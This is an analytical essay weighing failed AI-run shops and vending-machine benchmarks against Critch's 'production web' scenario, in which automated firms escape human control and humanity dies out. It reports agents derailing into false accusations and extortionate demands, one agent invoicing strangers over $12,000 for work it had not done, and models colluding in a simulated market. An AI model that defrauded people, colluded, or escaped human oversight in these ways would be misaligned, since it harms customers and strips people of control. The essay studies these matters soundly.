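# Whether the failures of AI-run businesses count as evidence against the production web

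## The production web story and what it assumes about AI companies

The production web is an imagined network of automated companies that supply each other and no longer need people or answer to them. Andrew Critch, a mathematician at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay he posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. In his story, companies that let AI make their decisions outcompete companies that people run, and humanity eventually dies out as a result. Real AI companies have so far done worse than the ones in the story. All 15 businesses that AI systems founded for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test from December 2026, lost money.

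Whether the losses count as evidence against the production web story depends on what Critch's scenario requires AI companies to be able to do, and at what point.

### The story in four versions

Version 1a of Critch's story begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing tech firms turn it into "management assistants". These programs read a company's cash flows, workflows and internal communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find they can automate most of their jobs by letting the software direct their staff, even in matters like settling conflicts. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, including the chief executive at some firms. Companies that hold back fall behind, which pushes everyone to automate further.

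Heavily automated firms respond faster and can handle more deals at once, and a small economy then forms among mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It also includes "precision manufacturing" companies, whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, a few 3D printers and electricity. Together these firms can keep operating without outside input. One of them develops an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software itself. Within a few years, machines replace all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

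At this stage most people would probably call the result a success, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But it is hard to tell what the companies are pursuing. Each one roughly maximises production in its sector, but its exact objective sits in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned during the early boom to yield productive business practices. Deals now go through so quickly that waiting for a bank wastes time, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an informative audit. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. The courts are little help, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from the low prices.

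By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are so widespread and well defended, and people depend on them so much for basic needs, that nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to keep people content, and less and less of the companies' activity benefits anyone. Farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which humans need but machines don't, dwindle until humans can no longer survive.

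Critch then retells the story with the actors in different roles. In version 1b, the original tool writes code from plain-language instructions, and software for managers comes later. In 1c, banks automate to keep up. Regulators also resist more and demand detailed reports on spending and its benefit to society, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. Some citizens ask for a shutdown, but governments find no way to carry one out short of civil war.

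Version 1d follows the same course very quickly. A fictional firm called CoinMart wants people to use its new digital currency, so it gives away bargaining software. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations, which here means programs that look for profitable deals on the web, broker them by email and take a cut. By day 150 these organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. By the end of the first year they are giving away houses. In the second year they start covering the Earth with factories, and the story ends the same way as 1a.

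None of the versions gives a date. The first three open with the word "Someday", the fourth counts from an unspecified Day 1, and Critch declines to take a position on how fast events could move in reality. In 1a to 1c, AI software arrives as a product inside firms that already have human managers, staff and customers, and it takes over their decisions piece by piece. No AI founds a company in these versions. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a plainer retelling of the scenario, companies never plan to automate fully but make one department after another more efficient. AI systems set up as traders in their own right only in 1d.

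### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The repetition is the argument. Critch wants readers to notice that the details change and the ending does not, and he has a name for whatever produces this: a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning a process that keeps heading for the same result whichever people, firms or machines carry out its steps. ("Agent" here has its older, wide sense of anyone or anything that acts.)

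Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is also agnostic about who fills which role, because whoever is in front picks the route, and that person may change several times along the way. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may therefore find it easier to talk the whole group out of going than to separate that person from the group. Critch suspects that some routes to an AI catastrophe are similar, in that fixing or closing a particular AI company may not avert the outcome, and may even be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face.

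Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the concept, argued in a comment under the name tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer, and the structure of the market around them, explain the important decisions better than any particular firm's character does. In his view, the relevant questions are whether monopolies and unions exist and where regulation fits in.

A process that recovers from disturbances usually has some mechanism that corrects them, as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. Critch calls this a control loop. In the production web, the loop is the competitive pressure on firms to automate because rivals that do so produce faster or more cheaply. If a company keeps its human managers, its products take longer or cost more, it loses business, and it either automates after all or shrinks. The economy then returns to its course toward automation without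 anyone having to intend it. The loop works the same way whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate. Someone who knows about the loop can therefore predict the drift from human work to machine work without knowing who will do what.

Critch gives two descriptions of the catastrophe, neither of which treats the process as having a will of its own. He regards them as compatible, like chemistry and biology as accounts of the human body. In the first, many separate actors each contributed to the disaster, and the natural remedy is to give every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. In the second, competition to produce gradually shut people out, and the natural remedy is to lower the competitive pressure and build ways of interacting that reward cooperation. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably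 necessary, but concedes that nobody has yet worked out how much competitive pressure would be tolerable. He also thinks some processes of this type can benefit people, and he endorses a proposal for one in which companies would compete to supply regulation for AI.

The essay does not measure how strong competitive pressure is. Critch relies on the reader's own sense of markets, suggesting that anyone who finds the stories easy to imagine probably finds the forces behind them realistic. This is a reasonable way to explain a mechanism, but it leaves open how much a firm loses by automating late, and how soon.

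### Five links

The story runs together several claims that could be true or false separately. Taken apart, it has five links.

1. **AI can do the work of running a firm at a competitive cost.** At the start of 1a this means analysing the accounts, advising on decisions and directing staff. Later it also means negotiating, engineering and, with robots, physical production. Critch stipulates the ability. The algorithm simply appears one day, and it works.

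2. **Competition makes firms adopt it.** Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale AI risks that Critch wrote with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, spell this link out more than the 2021 essay does. Some companies in their retelling keep human workers out of idealism, cannot match the prices of automated rivals, and quickly fall behind. Eventually almost every company has either closed or automated fully. Adoption spreads during a period when the technology really does help its users, and average quality of life rises in almost every country.

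3. **Automated firms come to trade mainly with each other.** The reason is speed. In *The AI Risk Spectrum* a steel company's purchasing algorithm learns that automated suppliers answer within seconds and human ones within hours, and it shifts its orders accordingly. When enough firms do this, and when their industries between them cover everything that each one needs, the loop closes. Critch and Russell point out that closed loops without people are nothing exotic. Algae turn sunlight and seawater into more algae, and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect.

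4. **What the firms pursue departs from what people need.** In the 2023 version the companies' objectives are a blend of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders. While people are customers and suppliers, pursuing those things mostly serves them too. Once the loop has closed, neither production nor consumption gives the companies a reason to look after anybody. This is the link that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, attacked in the comments on Critch's essay, asking why a firm whose AI does what the shareholders want would ever stop benefiting them.

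5. **People cannot stop them.** Auditors cannot follow what the companies do, whole populations depend on their products, and governments fail to agree on when to act. Critch and Russell compare the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. In the best case they can imagine, people do coordinate a shutdown and then live through decades of economic dislocation, possibly with famine.

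Competitive pressure directly drives links 2 and 3. It also affects link 5, because any country that restrains its automated companies risks losing them to one that does not.

### Agents, context windows and AI-run businesses

The nearest real counterpart to Critch's management assistant is the AI agent. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for programmers from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines an agent as a language model that uses tools autonomously in a loop. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so developers surround it with software that gives it access to tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this software scaffolding. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a request, for instance to send an email to a supplier. The software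 sends the email and adds the supplier's reply to the record. The model reads the longer record and makes its next request, and so on until the job is finished or someone stops it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may delegate tasks to other agents.

The instructions given to an AI agent running a business can be quite short. In Andon Labs' test *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. The instructions include its name, Charles Paxton, and the location of its machine, which stands outdoors in San Francisco and costs $2 a day to keep there. The agent gets an email address, a storage address and $500. It is told to expect no help and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. It has to work out for itself what to sell,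 where to buy it and what to charge.

A year is a long time for a language model because the model can take only a limited amount of text into account at one time, including the answer it is writing. This limit is called the context window. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* likens the window to working memory, as distinct from the large body of text the model learned from in training. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, 200,000 tokens come to about 500 pages, and Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest generally available model, has a window of one million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages. A single run of Vending-Bench 2 produces 60 to 100 million tokens, enough to fill that window 60 to 100 times.

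So the agent can never see its whole business year at once. Programmers commonly work around this by having the model summarise the record when the window is nearly full and start afresh from the summary, or by letting it write notes to a file and look them up later. Both methods lose information. Anthropic's engineers warn that an overly aggressive summary can drop a detail whose importance only becomes apparent later. Notes help only if the agent thinks to write them and later thinks to read them. By June, the agent may have lost track of a price that a supplier agreed to in March.

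Even within the context window, a model's recall gets less accurate as the text gets longer, an effect engineers call context rot. This is partly because the model relates every token to every other token, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs, and a text twice as long has four times as many. Models are also trained on fewer long texts than short ones. Anthropic describes the resulting loss of precision as gradual.

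An AI-run business is one in which an agent makes the commercial decisions, whether or not people do the physical work. A typical case is Project Vend, an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs with a real shop in Anthropic's office. A Claude model searched the web for products, wrote to wholesalers and dealt with customers. It had a tool for keeping notes on its balance and expected cash flow, because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed its context window. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves when the model emailed for help, and they also played the part of the wholesaler without the model knowing. The shop counts as an AI-run business because the model decided what to buy and sell. A company whose managers ask software for advice and then decide for themselves does not count, and Critch's story begins with a company of that kind.

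## What a failing AI business can count against

A vending machine is one of the simplest businesses. It stays in one place and sells a small range of products, and in the AI-run versions people do the physical work. Critch's production web needs AI that can run builders, utilities and factories. If the best models cannot make money selling snacks, it is natural to conclude that such companies are a long way off, and perhaps that they will never exist. Others conclude from the same losses that the technology is a year or two from working.

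### The sceptical reading

Journalists have put the doubts most bluntly. The Wall Street Journal let a Claude model run a vending machine in its office and ended the trial after three weeks, by which time the model had ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish. Wilkins opens his account for the news site Futurism, *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, by asking "Still think AI is ready to revolutionize the economy?"

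In 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the local news site SFGate, who concluded that Luna can't turn a profit, sells nothing people want and still needs humans to approve its decisions. The reporter also thought the experiment was too poorly designed to yield proper results. If so, the shop's losses are weak evidence for the sceptics as well.

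Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, predicted on 1 January 2025 that AI agents would get endless hype that year and remain far from reliable outside very narrow uses. He returned to the prediction with five months of the year left, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025). Once the year was over, the computer scientist Cal Newport agreed in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, which describes an OpenAI agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Newport thinks agents did become useful for programming, but says that nothing comparable appeared for other kinds of work. Both men are writing about the products of 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced.

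The sceptics have a better argument in The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. The article covers CEO-Bench, a test in which an agent has a million dollars and 500 simulated days to run an invented software company. According to The Decoder, agents are improving fast at individual tasks, but steering a whole organisation toward long-term goals is a different problem. If that is right, an agent could become excellent at writing code and answering email without getting much closer to running a firm.

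Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that an agent run by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, had to buy supplies for a Fortune conference while dozens of people sent it requests at once. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before. Petersson is no sceptic, but he says that his agents do well with a single task and that simpler businesses suit them better.

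Wilkins is mocking the idea that AI will soon transform the economy, and Marcus and Newport are holding the industry to its promises for 2025. None of them is arguing about the production web, so the objection to Critch is a reconstruction. The objection is that his story needs AI that can manage whole industries, and today's AI can't manage a kiosk, so the story is either far off or wrong.

### The reply

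"Far off" and "wrong" are very different conclusions, and the reply to the sceptics accepts only a mild version of the first.

In *Project Vend*, a report on the first month of its failing AI-run shop, Anthropic admits that it would not hire the model to run a vending business, but concludes that AI middle managers are "plausibly on the horizon". It blames many of the mistakes on things that engineers can change, such as the model's instructions, its search tool and its lack of a customer database. It expects models to improve at long tasks in any case. It also points out that companies don't need a perfect AI manager, only one that can compete with people at a lower cost in some cases.

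Anthropic also says that a model's failure to run such a simple business would suggest that "vibe management" will not *yet* follow "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain language and a model writes it. Because of the "yet", a failure would be evidence about when models will manage businesses, not about whether they ever will.

In June 2026 Petersson told Fortune that AI could already run a vending business, and that it was maybe two years from running something like Walmart and maybe five from running health care. He doubts that people could do much better than the agent that now runs the vending machine in Anthropic's office. He also warns established companies about new rivals with basically no humans, which is close to what Critch means by competitive pressure.

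Both companies have a commercial interest in this view. Anthropic sells the models, and Andon Labs has begun to offer Pion, a platform for handing a business over to agents. The record is also more ambiguous than Petersson makes it sound. Anthropic's shop became profitable after Andon Labs put another agent above the shopkeeper to set its sales targets, but Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* raises the possibility that the shop became profitable because customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

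Andon Labs connects its shops with the danger of losing control over AI. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on its investor's site, calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" and presents the company's real businesses as a place to test ways of controlling AI. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Petersson says that most people think of AIs as chatbots and can't see how a chatbot could take over the world. He wants a shop he can point to as proof that AI is already more than that. His point is about what AI can do, and it doesn't involve the competition between firms that drives Critch's story.

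The rest of the reply is again a reconstruction, this time from Critch's own essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which he published about four years before Anthropic's shop opened. He asks readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology takes off. His main claim is that if AI can do the work of running a firm at a competitive cost, then competition makes firms adopt it, and the later links follow. A shop that loses money in 2026 is evidence that AI can't yet do that work at a competitive cost, at least for that sort of shop, but it has no bearing on what would follow if it could.

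Evidence about the "then" has to come from work that AI can already do well. One source is *Creative destruction* (2026), an experiment in which games made entirely by AI competed in a market with games made by amateurs and professionals. The researchers were looking for ways people might keep a role in production as AI improves. The AI games did better than both groups' games, even when the researchers made it obvious to buyers that no human had been involved. The human producers had expected to outsell the AI, and changed their minds only after watching it work. If buyers had turned away from the AI games, the result would have counted against Critch's second link, that competition makes firms adopt AI. However, the experiment covers only one product and the customers' side of that link, and doesn't test whether managers hand over their own decisions.

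Economic theory is also relevant to the "then". *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which competing firms automate more than is good for them collectively. In the model, only a tax on automation slows this automation, while retraining and income support do not. The model is deliberately simple, with one sector, one period and identical firms. It makes Critch's mechanism more coherent, but like his essay, it can't be used to measure how strong the pressure is in a real industry.

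### How much a failure counts

A result counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made that result less likely than its rivals did. An empty railway track at noon is hardly evidence against a one o'clock train, because the track would be empty then whether or not the train was coming. If the track is still empty at ten past one, that is fairly good evidence against the train.

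The probability of a result, supposing that a hypothesis is true, is called its likelihood. To update on a result, one takes the hypothesis's prior (its probability before the result came in), multiplies it by the likelihood, and divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the new probabilities again add up to 1:

P(hypothesis | result) = prior × likelihood ÷ sum of (prior × likelihood) over all hypotheses

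The numbers here are invented. Suppose AI firms will become competitive with human-run ones by 2030 (prior probability 0.3), after 2040 (0.4), or never (0.3). The decade in between gets no probability, to keep the sums short. Suppose also that the AI-run shops of 2025 and 2026 fail. The probability of that failure was 0.98 if AI firms will never be competitive, and 0.95 if they will be competitive only after 2040.

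People disagree about how likely failure is if AI firms will be competitive by 2030. Someone who expects AI businesses to keep failing until shortly before they succeed might say 0.8. The three products are then 0.24, 0.38 and 0.294, which add up to 0.914, and the probability of "by 2030" falls from 0.3 to 0.24 ÷ 0.914, or about 0.26. A sceptic might answer that if AI were only four years from running competitive firms, most kiosks would be working by now, and put the likelihood at 0.3. With everything else unchanged, the probability of "by 2030" then falls to about 0.12.

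Rising test scores are evidence too, and the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has roughly tripled within ten months. Suppose the probability of such a rise is 0.7 if AI firms will be competitive by 2030, 0.3 if they will be competitive only after 2040, and 0.15 if they never will be. Someone who put the probability of competitive AI firms by 2030 at 0.26 after the failures would then raise it to about 0.52, well above their original 0.3. The sceptic, using the same three figures, would go from 0.12 to about 0.28, almost back to their starting point.

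| Competitive AI firms arrive | Prior | After the failures, if their likelihood under "by 2030" is 0.8 | After the failures, if it is 0.3 | After the failures (0.8) and the rise in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| After 2040 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Never | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The failures change the estimate of when AI firms will be competitive much more than the estimate of whether they ever will be. The probability that they ever will be falls from 0.70 to 0.68 on the first set of figures and to 0.62 on the sceptic's. The probability of the conditional claim doesn't change, because the shops were equally likely to fail whether or not competition would one day force companies to automate.

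It would be a mistake to run this calculation once for every failed shop, because multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the failures are independent of each other, given the hypothesis. They aren't, since Andon Labs was involved in most of the shops, and agents in different shops share weaknesses such as the limited context window. Someone who counted five failures separately, at 0.8, 0.95 and 0.98 each time, would lower the probability of "by 2030" to about 0.14 on what may be little more than one observation. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks that simulated profits don't carry over to real shops should choose likelihoods for the rise in scores that are closer together, which would make the jump to 0.52 smaller.

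### How long before arrival do failures last?

So the dispute comes down to what AI companies should look like now if they are going to be competitive in a few years.

One reason to expect AI firms to fail until late is that a firm makes a profit only when its costs are below the price it can charge. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a human-run firm can supply something for $10. An AI firm that needs $30, $20 or even $11 to supply it loses money at that price, but one that needs $9.50 can take the whole market. The AI firm's costs have been falling all along, but anyone who looked only at profit would have seen repeated failures and then a sudden success.

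*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which a jump of this kind is possible. If the economy is already split between firms with only human workers and firms with only machines, a small improvement in AI can change which industry structures are stable and eliminate the human-only firms. In the model's other case, firms use both humans and machines and gradually reduce their share of humans, so the change appears first inside ordinary companies. In either case, a shop without a human decision-maker is a poor early indicator. A model can only show that a sudden change is possible, and today's economy, where most companies using AI also employ people, looks more like the gradual case.

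A good sceptical reply to the threshold argument is that each trade has its own threshold, and AI should cross the easiest ones first. Vending is surely among the easiest. Petersson's own estimates of zero, two and five years assume such an order. On this view, if AI firms can compete across the economy by 2030, there ought to be plenty of profitable AI kiosks by 2026.

How much a failure counts also depends on what went wrong. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes Mona, an agent that ran a Stockholm café for Andon Labs. Mona arranged the electricity, the internet, a permit for outdoor seating and accounts with wholesalers, but then ordered too much bread on some days and ordered it too late on others. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window. If she is right,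 better memory would fix much of the problem, and the café's losses are about what one would expect a few years before success. A failure would be stronger evidence against the production web if the agent had no idea what people want to buy.

According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company in Make Me a Million-Bench had $1,000 and 77 hours to make a profit. Their losses are informative only to the extent that capable human founders would have done better with the same money and time. I would guess that most of those founders would have lost money too.

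The reply to the sceptics gets weaker every year that the shops keep losing money. Whatever likelihood one gives today's failures on the hypothesis that AI firms are competitive by 2030, similar failures should get a lower one as that date approaches. If kiosks like these are still failing at the end of 2029, even an optimist might give that a likelihood of 0.1. Starting from the original priors, the probability of the hypothesis would then drop to about 0.04.

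### What would count against the story

One objection is that if no failure in 2026 can count against Critch's story, the story gives us no information about 2026. Critch gives no dates, so a defender can always respond to a failed shop by saying that it is too early. But a defender who sets failing shops aside because they bear only on timing can't then present a profitable shop as a sign that the rest of the story is coming true.

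A dated forecast makes the first link, that AI can run a firm at a competitive cost, easier to test. Petersson roughly estimates that AI should be able to run something like Walmart by about the middle of 2028. If it plainly can't by then, he was too optimistic. It would be stronger evidence against the link if real shops kept losing money after engineers had fixed the known faults, even as test scores kept climbing. The AI's cost matters as well as its skill. According to the SFGate reporter, Andon Market's revenue was far below what Luna's model cost to run. Even a competent AI manager wouldn't threaten competitors if it cost more than its shop took in.

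The second link is that competition makes firms adopt AI. One commenter on Critch's essay, who otherwise admired it, objected that it assumes large parts of the economy always make the most efficient change available. Big companies can often stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. This is testable. If AI management were clearly cheaper in some industry for several years and the human-managed firms kept their market share, Critch's control loop would be much weaker than he supposes. The buyers in *Creative destruction* didn't rebel, but the games didn't affect anyone's pension or medical care.

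Automated firms will end up trading mainly with each other only if speed matters more to them than whatever human suppliers do better. If purchasing software were free to choose suppliers and kept ordering from slower human-run firms because of their prices or reliability, that would count against this outcome. So would an essential input that machines never become able to supply, since a single one would keep automated firms dependent on humans.

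A failed business can support the story's fourth link, that what the companies pursue departs from what people need. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that were each given $300 and told to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, and one billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. The lack of revenue is evidence that AI agents can't yet run a business competently, but the invoices are evidence that an agent told only to make money may try to get it at other people's expense. If agents with the same freedom and instruction made good profits and still dealt honestly with everyone, that would support Christiano's objection to this link.

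So far, people have been able to stop such companies easily. The Wall Street Journal switched off its vending machine, Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, and Swedish labour inspectors examined Mona's café and passed it. None of this tests Critch's fifth link, because nobody needed those businesses. A real test would involve a profitable automated company that a great many people rely on. If a government closed or restructured one, and the business didn't move to a more permissive country, that would be strong evidence against the end of the story.

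## Simulated businesses: how agents lose the thread, and how fast scores have risen

Most of the evidence that AI is getting better at running businesses comes from simulations. A researcher can give every model the same shop, rerun the same year several times and compare the results, which nobody can do with a real shop. The best-known series of these tests began in February 2025 with a simulated vending machine.

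### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep in place. The agent could search the web, read and write emails, and end the day when it had nothing more to do. It had to instruct a second model, the sub-agent, to stock the machine, collect the cash or set prices.

The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its own record, or about 75 pages. To make up for this, it had a scratchpad for notes, a store for facts filed under labels, and a database it could search by meaning.

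The agent looked up real wholesalers and wrote to them, but the emails never left the simulation, and a language model wrote the replies. Equations simulated the customers, making sales of each product depend on its price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. The agent could learn about these effects only by watching what sold.

A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on net worth, meaning cash plus the value of unsold stock. They also had one person do the task once.

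Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with $2,218 on average, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907. The person finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended at $476 and o3-mini's at $369, both less than they had started with. The averages are even less representative for the weaker models. Gemini 1.5 Flash made money in one run out of five and failed within a few days in the other four, so its average doesn't describe any of its runs.

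The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they repeated the task. We can't check this from a single run, but it sounds right. In its good runs, Sonnet did better than the person, and it detected that sales were higher on certain days, which the person had missed. So even in early 2025 the best models could run a simulated vending machine, but nobody could rely on them to keep doing it.

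### From a delivery date to the FBI

Every model derailed in some runs. An agent derails when it loses track of its task during a long run and then acts on false beliefs, repeats itself or stops working. The causes were mostly trivial, and the most common involved a delivery date.

When the agent placed an order, the supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods were already in storage, although in the simulation they might arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to stock. A person would have waited a few hours and checked again. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead decided that the business had failed and declared it closed.

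The simulation kept charging $2 a day, a routine fee for an open business. But the agent now thought it had no business, so it mistook the fee for theft. It sent "All Departments" an emergency email about unauthorised fees, then reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Whenever the agent did nothing, the software sent it a standard reminder to continue its mission. The agent replied that the business was dead and that the matter was now one for law enforcement. It said that $24 had been stolen so far and that another $476 was still under attack. The $24 was twelve days' fees, and the $476 would have paid the fee for another 238 days. The agent answered later reminders by saying that the laws of physics made it impossible for the business to exist, and its last message was blank.

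Other models made much the same mistake but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not execute, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged its balance as only a few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it out of $272.50. It wrote to him every day and finally gave him one second to pay $30,926.50.

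Agents rarely recovered, but in one case Gemini 2.0 Flash did. It had given up, and as the reminders kept coming, it began to write about itself as a character in a story. In the story, the character rereads an old email and notices its date. The agent then worked out that the goods had arrived after its failed attempt to stock the machine, and it went back to selling.

### Whether a full memory explains the collapses

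Context rot, the loss of recall in long texts, is an obvious possible cause. An agent might perform well for some weeks and then fail because its record has grown too long for it to recall reliably.

To test this, Backlund and Petersson compared when each model stopped selling with when its 30,000-token memory filled up. Sonnet's memory filled up after 51 days on average, but the model kept selling until day 102. Haiku stopped selling on day 8, before its memory filled up on day 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was 0.167, which means that one date can account for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

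Backlund and Petersson also gave GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. That fits the general finding that long inputs hurt performance, but 60,000 tokens was well within what the model could accept. They conclude that growing input can't be the whole explanation.

I think they are right about that, but forgetting is harder to rule out. Once the memory was full, every new message pushed an old one out, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. Nine averages are also very little data. The best evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation is the delivery mistake. The agent had the date in front of it and drew the wrong conclusion, so more memory would not have helped. The same may be true of some of the faults in Andon Labs' real shops that look like forgetting.

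Removing the daily fee didn't help either. GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day.

### A harder test and a score that nearly tripled

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench 2, the year-long version of the test, in November 2025. The starting money and the daily fee stayed the same, but unsold stock no longer counts towards the score. The run ends if the agent fails to pay the fee for eleven days in a row.

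The new version draws on problems with the company's real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or offer one thing and deliver another, and even the honest ones try to get as much as they can out of the agent. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers the agent trusts may go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

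Not all models coped with the hostile suppliers. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The model also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each. Andon Labs suspected that it trusted people too much.

Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November 2025, averaging $5,478 over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 later raised the record to $8,018, and Claude Opus 4.7 to $10,937. By early August 2026, when Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported on the test, Claude Opus 5 had reached $11,182. That $245 gain is far smaller than the margins of more than $1,000 that Andon Labs gives for both scores, so it was hardly an advance. In September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, with a margin of $1,074.

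The newest scores are from later that month. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives six-run averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than its predecessor, Opus 5. A company's newer model usually runs the machine better than its older one, but not always.

As scores have risen, the kind of failure has changed. In early 2025, the success of a run depended mostly on whether the agent derailed, but among today's leading models it depends more on the prices they pay for stock. Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining hard or by finding better suppliers.

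### What a good player could earn

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says in its description of the test that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, and that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what skilled humans can. GPT-6 Astra's score is about a quarter of that $63,000.

But the $63,000 is a calculation by Andon Labs, and no human has earned it. Andon Labs started with the most profitable product any model had found in the first round of tests, family-size bags of Doritos. It assumed that a good player could get suppliers down to half price and use the first 60 days of sales to learn how best to stock the machine. Such a player would make $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or a little over $62,000, which Andon Labs gives as roughly $63,000 for the year.

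Andon Labs thinks the estimate is low and says there is no ceiling. Its real vending machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500 each, and nothing in the simulation stops an agent from selling goods like that. People have also often talked the real machines into giving them things for free. The simulated suppliers are language models too, so a clever enough agent might get free goods from them in the same way.

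On the other hand, the estimate assumes that the player makes no serious mistakes and is given the best product from someone else's search. The only person known to have played either version finished the first with $844. That game was much shorter, and one attempt is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat $63,000 as what an ordinary competent shopkeeper would earn. The figure is more useful as a fixed point, well above today's scores, for measuring how fast models are improving.

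### Two lines to $63,000

Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record-setting models and finds that the top score rises by $822 a month. If that continued from GPT-6 Astra's score, the time left would be

(63,000 − 15,515) ÷ 822 ≈ 58 months

which leads to about July 2031.

The record also fits a curve that doubles at a constant rate. Between November 2025 and September 2026 the top score grew from $5,478 to $15,515, a factor of 2.83 in ten months, so it doubled about every 6.7 months. To get from $15,515 to $63,000 it would have to grow by another factor of 4.06. At the same pace this takes

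10 × ln 4.06 ÷ ln 2.83 ≈ 13.5 months

so a model would get there around November 2027. The two dates are more than three and a half years apart, and they come from the same leaderboard.

A single model can shift these projected dates substantially. In early August 2026 the record was Opus 5's $11,182, and the same doubling calculation would have given a date in the spring of 2028. GPT-6 Astra moved that date forward by about half a year. The straight-line projection is steadier because it uses more models, but it also depends on which models are included. Over the ten months since Gemini 3 Pro, the record has risen by about $1,000 a month rather than $822, and at that rate the straight line would reach $63,000 in 2030.

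By March 2027, steady growth of $822 a month would bring the top score to about $20,400, while doubling at a constant rate would bring it to about $29,000. The two lines will then be easy to tell apart, but the one that fits better will still only describe past scores.

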